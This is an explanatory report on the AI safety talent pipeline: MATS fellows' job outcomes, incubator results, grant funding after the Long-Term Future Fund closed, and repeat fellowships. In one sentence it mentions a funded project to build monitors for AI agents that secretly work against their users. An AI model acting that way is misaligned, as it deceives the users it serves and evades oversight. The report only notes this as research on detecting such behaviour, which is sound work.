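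Kidd thought Habryka was seeing a move from theoretical to empirical research. He said the share of strong Connectors among fellows had fallen, but their number had probably risen because the cohorts were larger. He conceded that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, which he considered an improvement. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups several times, but few fellows took part.

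Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes partly agreed with each of them. This person thought quality had slipped a little, with fewer standout fellows but also fewer very weak ones. Some fellows in the later group seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested the change came about because the first cohorts had drawn on a limited supply of people who had followed AI safety for years. These are only impressions, but a short test at the start and end of each programme could measure how well fellows understand AI risk.

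### Easy problems and faster AI

A more basic objection is that new groups may do work that does not help. One critic told Kidd that people who set out to solve the hard parts of alignment tend to end up on easier problems that are ultimately useless, and that MATS had dropped mentors who worked on the hard parts. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, that the decision had been difficult, and that MATS had consulted experts in their fields. Counting organisations or papers cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about which research matters.

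Habryka expected many young founders to end up selling training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, to AI companies. He thought this would make things somewhat worse by helping to build stronger AI. Kidd knew of two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would follow.

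Hobbhahn had already addressed the fear that safety groups might speed up AI. He thought that in 2023 no organisation with less than about $50 million could come close to training the most advanced models. He advised funders to choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and groups to be careful about what they publish. The cost of training limits the danger that a small group will build such a model itself, but a large company could still use the group's ideas or tools. An organisation can also change after it is funded, as OpenAI did after an early grant from Open Philanthropy. Hobbhahn named that grant as a possible reason for funders' caution.

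### What the incubators have produced

Hobbhahn asked for a standard guide to starting an AI safety organisation. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) announced a public list of investors, tools and incubators, which are programmes that help founders start an organisation by giving them advice, contacts and sometimes money. The list was built largely at Kidd's suggestion. Several incubators have now reported results.

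Catalyze Impact's pilot in the winter of 2024–25 drew over 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations. Participants said it had either made their organisation possible or saved them 11 months on average, Catalyze Impact (2025) reports, though it is hard for them to know how they would have fared without the programme. At least seven of the 11 organisations had a single founder when Catalyze Impact introduced them, so the immediate effect on jobs was small. Most were seeking between $50,000 and $700,000 in funding. Before the pilot, the organisers had aimed for at least 30% of them to raise over $1 million each within a year, according to Manifund's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*. Catalyze Impact's 2025 summary does not give the percentage that did.

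Seldon Labs, which backs for-profit security companies, says the companies in its first batch raised over $10 million in total and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened anyway, one of its founders claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment. He also credited the programme with one company's successful funding round, so the programme's effect may be several times larger than $565,000, but it is probably well short of $10 million.

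Halcyon Futures reports the largest numbers. According to Founder Lodge, its founder, Mike McCormick, says it helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years and helped them raise over $300 million. That averages about $15 million each, though a few big funding rounds could account for most of it. The incubators' totals also overlap, since Andon Labs was in Seldon's first batch and Granted AI, a grants directory, lists it in Halcyon's portfolio. The totals also don't show how many juniors these companies employ or how much of their work reduces catastrophic risk.

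Constellation has moved towards more established founders. Its earlier incubator accepted people who were still working out an idea. The Founders Residency starting in January 2027 will take three to six teams that have decided what to build, and Constellation expects most of them to have funding already. It thinks people who are still exploring ideas have plenty of support, and that the harder part comes later, when a founder has a plan but few staff or contacts. If it is right, another programme for people who don't yet have an idea would add little.

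*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and no incubator that had published data on a shortage. It also names Apollo Research as an organisation that grew out of MATS. Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo, had failed to get an AI safety job in 2022, so a rule that only established people should found organisations would probably have excluded him. By December 2025 Apollo was one of 11 grantees sharing more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo's project was to build monitors for AI agents that secretly work against their users. A former Apollo researcher, Jake Mendel, now makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, so Apollo has also helped train one of the field's scarce grantmakers. But Apollo is unusually successful, so it is weak evidence of how the typical new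 organisation would do.

Ronak Mehta, a former MATS fellow, had a harder time. Mehta entered Catalyze's pilot with a plan to automate safety research using AI agents and teamed up with another founder there who had a similar plan. They raised $125,000 in 2025. Mehta says that more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors, and that the rest cannot pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. That partnership ended, a second failed, and AI companies' own coding tools overtook parts of the product. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed $1 million budget, citing too little research experience, and Mehta closed the project.

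Mehta came to think that a grant too small for the work can be worse than none, because it keeps a founder trying without enough money to succeed. The smaller version of Hobbhahn's starter package is $100,000 to $200,000 for two people over six months, about what Mehta had.

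## What happens to fellows after the programme

If fellowships train far more people than the field can employ, many fellows should struggle to find work afterwards. As a rough test, Marius Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS fellows to be hired immediately after the programme. He wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field was nowhere near that.

Nobody can apply the test today exactly as he worded it, because about three quarters of MATS fellows go on to the extension, so at most a quarter could start a job straight after the main programme. A better measure is how many have a post some months after their MATS funding ends. Nobody has published that figure for a whole cohort, but several sources provide close approximations.

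### How many find a post

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to get 78%.

The other 85 alumni could change the picture a great deal. The table shows the extremes.

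| Alumni who were | Among those who replied | If none of the other 85 were | If all of the other 85 were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| working or interning in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| doing that or independent research | 78% | 36% | 90% |

The 36%, for example, is the 56 people behind the 78% divided by all 157 alumni. Neither extreme is likely. But for half of all alumni to have had a job or internship, 44 of the 85 who didn't reply would have needed one, a slightly higher rate than among those who did. People whose careers are going well are probably more willing to answer a survey from their old programme, so MATS had probably not reached Hobbhahn's half by 2024, even though internships counted and these alumni had had months or years to look.

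Alumni who reached interviews did fairly well. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. MATS did not separate the remaining 46% into people who failed in the first round and people who never applied.

A smaller follow-up shows more clearly what fellows were doing. In 2024, 36 fellows took part in a four-month extension that ended in July, and 18 of them answered questions from MATS about five months later. MATS reports that of those 18, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% had no job. The result seems less encouraging given who was paying them, though it would otherwise look good for a difficult job market.

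Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, three were unemployed, one had co-founded an organisation and one was building skills in industry outside AI safety. MATS's summary puts only 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations, but a later passage puts about 17% (three people) at established organisations, which would account for the remaining three. If each person falls into one category, at most four of the 11 full-time safety workers, including the co-founder, had a post at an organisation, and at least seven were independent researchers or doctoral students.

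Almost all of the 16 fellows who described their plans near the end of the extension had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had aimed for a leading AI company and got a job there. Most of the fellows worried about their technical readiness and mentioned job adverts asking for three to five years of engineering experience. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a failure of its own career support and partly to having more interested researchers than positions.

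Eighteen people is a small sample, and it leaves out anyone hired directly from the main programme, who would not have needed an extension. But mentors had endorsed these fellows, and their research plans had passed a review, so this is fairly strong evidence that good junior researchers had trouble finding posts in late 2024.

More recent figures are higher but harder to interpret. In 2025 MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. It now gives a figure of 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The fall does not show that prospects got worse, because MATS changed the wording of the category and the newer group includes people who have had less time to settle into work. MATS does not say how many of the 75% are in jobs, on grants or in further study.

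MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, from perhaps a quarter of them. It warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented, and treats the results as an upper bound. Even if all 123 had jobs in the field, the survey would show only that at least about 27% of all alumni did.

### Fellowships run by an employer

The best placement figures come from Anthropic, which hires from its own four-month fellowship. More than 200 people have taken part in it since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full time on AI safety. Anthropic said in an earlier job advert that over 40% had received a full-time offer, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25% to 50% across cohorts. These figures are compatible, since some people decline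 offers and cohorts differ.

Anthropic adds that many more fellows went on to safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. If that was about another 15%, the programme meets Hobbhahn's standard, at least if a short delay is allowed. But the fellowship doubles as a long work trial for a company with money to hire. Anthropic's staff watch each fellow work for four months, which gives them the kind of evidence employers say they trust most. MATS and other independent programmes can introduce fellows to employers, but they cannot offer research jobs themselves.

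Most other programmes publish less. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, has had over 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows at organisations such as RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, which shows that alumni can get good posts but not how often they do.

Christopher Clay tried to fill this gap by going through 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI. He estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He extracted the data with AI tools and judged for himself whose work counted as AI safety, and he describes the result as a rough indication. He could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimates are a third to a half of all alumni. If everyone else had left the field, the true share would be between 27% and 40%, close to the lower bound from MATS's 2024 survey.

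A reader pointed out that Clay found 218 MATS profiles, though MATS claimed 446 alumni. People who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profile because it means little to their new employer. Successful people may also drop it to avoid messages from strangers, but the reader thought this less likely.

### Who and what the figures leave out

"Working in AI safety" can mean a permanent post, a doctorate, a six-month grant or another fellowship. When people say the field has too few jobs, they mean permanent posts. Some jobs are also hard to classify. One of three MATS alumni who described their work as making AI more capable was doing "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, which someone else might well count as safety work. By MATS's count, its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every job in AI capabilities.

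The outcomes also cover only people who were accepted. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. When the acceptance rate was about 15%, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that many of the people it rejected were very capable researchers or engineers, and that some already had AI safety experience and could find no better option.

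A high placement rate at MATS is good evidence that employers value its fellows, but weak evidence that the field has enough posts. If the number of posts is fixed, a fellow who gets one takes it from another applicant. MATS could therefore place nearly all its fellows while people from less selective programmes, or from none, found almost no posts.

It is also unclear how much of the fellows' success is due to the fellowship. A programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty picks people who would often have done well anyway. Kidd says that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor replied to their emails. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. However, one former machine learning engineer thought that staying in their old job would have made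 them a better engineer, and AI safety employers are short of experienced engineers.

In a September job advert, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will arrange for randomly chosen groups of informed evaluators to review the outcome data, and will estimate what an additional fellow or mentor adds. MATS says it wants to measure the difference the programme makes instead of counting successful alumni.

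### Independent research on a grant

Many fellows fill the gap after a fellowship with independent research. They propose a project to a fund, ask for money to cover living costs and computing, and work on the project for some months. A grant lets them finish a paper they couldn't complete in a three-month fellowship, and choose their own question. It also lets them show that they can work alone, which employers say they look for.

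The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years a main source of this money. According to EA Funds, which ran the fund, it made over 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million. That is about $42,000 per grant and roughly 90 grants a year, some of which went to organisations and other kinds of project. Even if every grant had gone to a former fellow, the LTFF could have supported only a small part of the 2,000 or more fellows expected this year.

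Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid". He thought it could work for a while for a small group of people, but that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. In his experience women were also less willing than men to do it, though he stressed that this was anecdotal. He knew of people at technology companies who would leave for a job at a safety organisation but not for a grant. He also thought most people work better in a team and enjoy it more.

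Several people who tried it agree with him. One reader of his post had led a team as a machine learning engineer, then spent a year and a half on alignment research with help from a small LTFF grant. Many safety organisations had rejected the reader, who was "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues". According to a later note, the comment led to a good position. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short grants too stressful to continue with.

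Independent research on grants went badly for those people, at least for a time, but a fund might reasonably prefer it to the alternatives. The LTFF manager who favoured individual researchers over most new organisations in 2023 expected to keep doing so even if donations doubled, and even if that meant accepting researchers below the fund's bar at the time. A failed grant to one person costs tens of thousands of dollars and ends by itself, whereas a new organisation needs several salaries and somebody able to lead it. But a grant creates no lasting post, so the researcher has to look for work again when it runs out.

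MATS's extension began as a mixture of independent research and employment. In 2024 fellows had to find their own funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, while MATS provided a research manager and office access. Many went to London, partly because foreign researchers could stay there for up to six months, compared with about three in the United States. Mentors gave them less time than before. Some felt isolated, and former fellows advised later ones to look for collaborators early. But about 75% of participants published their research in some form, and many said the extension was the only time they had produced work that others could judge.

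MATS itself now pays for the extension, and over 80% of fellows are accepted, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend with it. Much of the work that fellows would once have done on LTFF grants therefore happens within the programme. This addresses some of Hobbhahn's objections, since fellows get colleagues and steadier pay, but they still have no job at the end.

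### Grants after the LTFF

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers stepped down and closed it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders had set up large programmes for career changes and technical research, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals had also caused legal difficulties, taken a disproportionate amount of time and put the fund's parent charity at more risk, so the lead manager had become more cautious about which grants to consider.

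About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka on which several funders assess the same applications. Its first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, and individuals can apply. The other $0.9 million or so will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the fund's typical grants as $10,000 to $150,000. If its grants were the same average size as the LTFF's, its starting money would pay for about two dozen.

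Individuals can still get money, possibly more than before, but the new fund's priorities are almost the reverse of what the LTFF manager described in 2023. EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for developing people but lacks organisations to employ them. It wants to use small early grants to make founding an organisation less risky. A fellow who needs six months to finish a paper may be eligible, but one who wants to test an idea for an organisation fits the fund's purpose better. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing as well.

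### Repeat fellowships

Some fellows do another fellowship instead. In Clay's data, 11.1% of fellows had done another fellowship after the one he studied, and 12.4% had done one before it. He considered this inefficient, because all nine programmes are meant to come late enough in a career to lead to a job. Critics of the pipeline go further and see such programmes as a waiting room, where people collect stipends because nobody will hire them.

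One commenter found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, but was not worried. They argued that undergraduates often do several internships at different companies, and nobody takes this as a sign that the internships failed. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

The differences between programmes give some support to the comparison with internships. At ERA, 20.2% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before. At MATS, 6.9% did another afterwards and 15.1% had done one before. Clay also found 13 people who had moved directly between ERA and GovAI. If people were simply repeating fellowships without progressing, one would expect less of a pattern. It seems more likely that ERA often comes early in a career and MATS late, even if their organisers think of both as a last step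 before a job.

But 6.9% probably understates how long MATS fellows wait. Clay's profiles include people who were still on a fellowship and had not yet had a chance to do another. Extensions at the same programme, grants and doctorates also do not count as repeats. Someone could spend more than three years at MATS, doing the twelve-week programme, a twelve-month extension and a two-year Residency, without being counted as a repeat fellow.

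Whether those years are wasted depends on the work and the supervision. A researcher who publishes, learns to run projects and starts guiding newer fellows is much like a postdoctoral researcher at a university, and may become one of the senior people the field lacks. Six of the 18 fellows in MATS's follow-up were doing independent research five months after their extension ended. Of the 16 who had described their plans, several said they worried about the stability of independent research, and some asked whether their best realistic option was to apply to MATS again.
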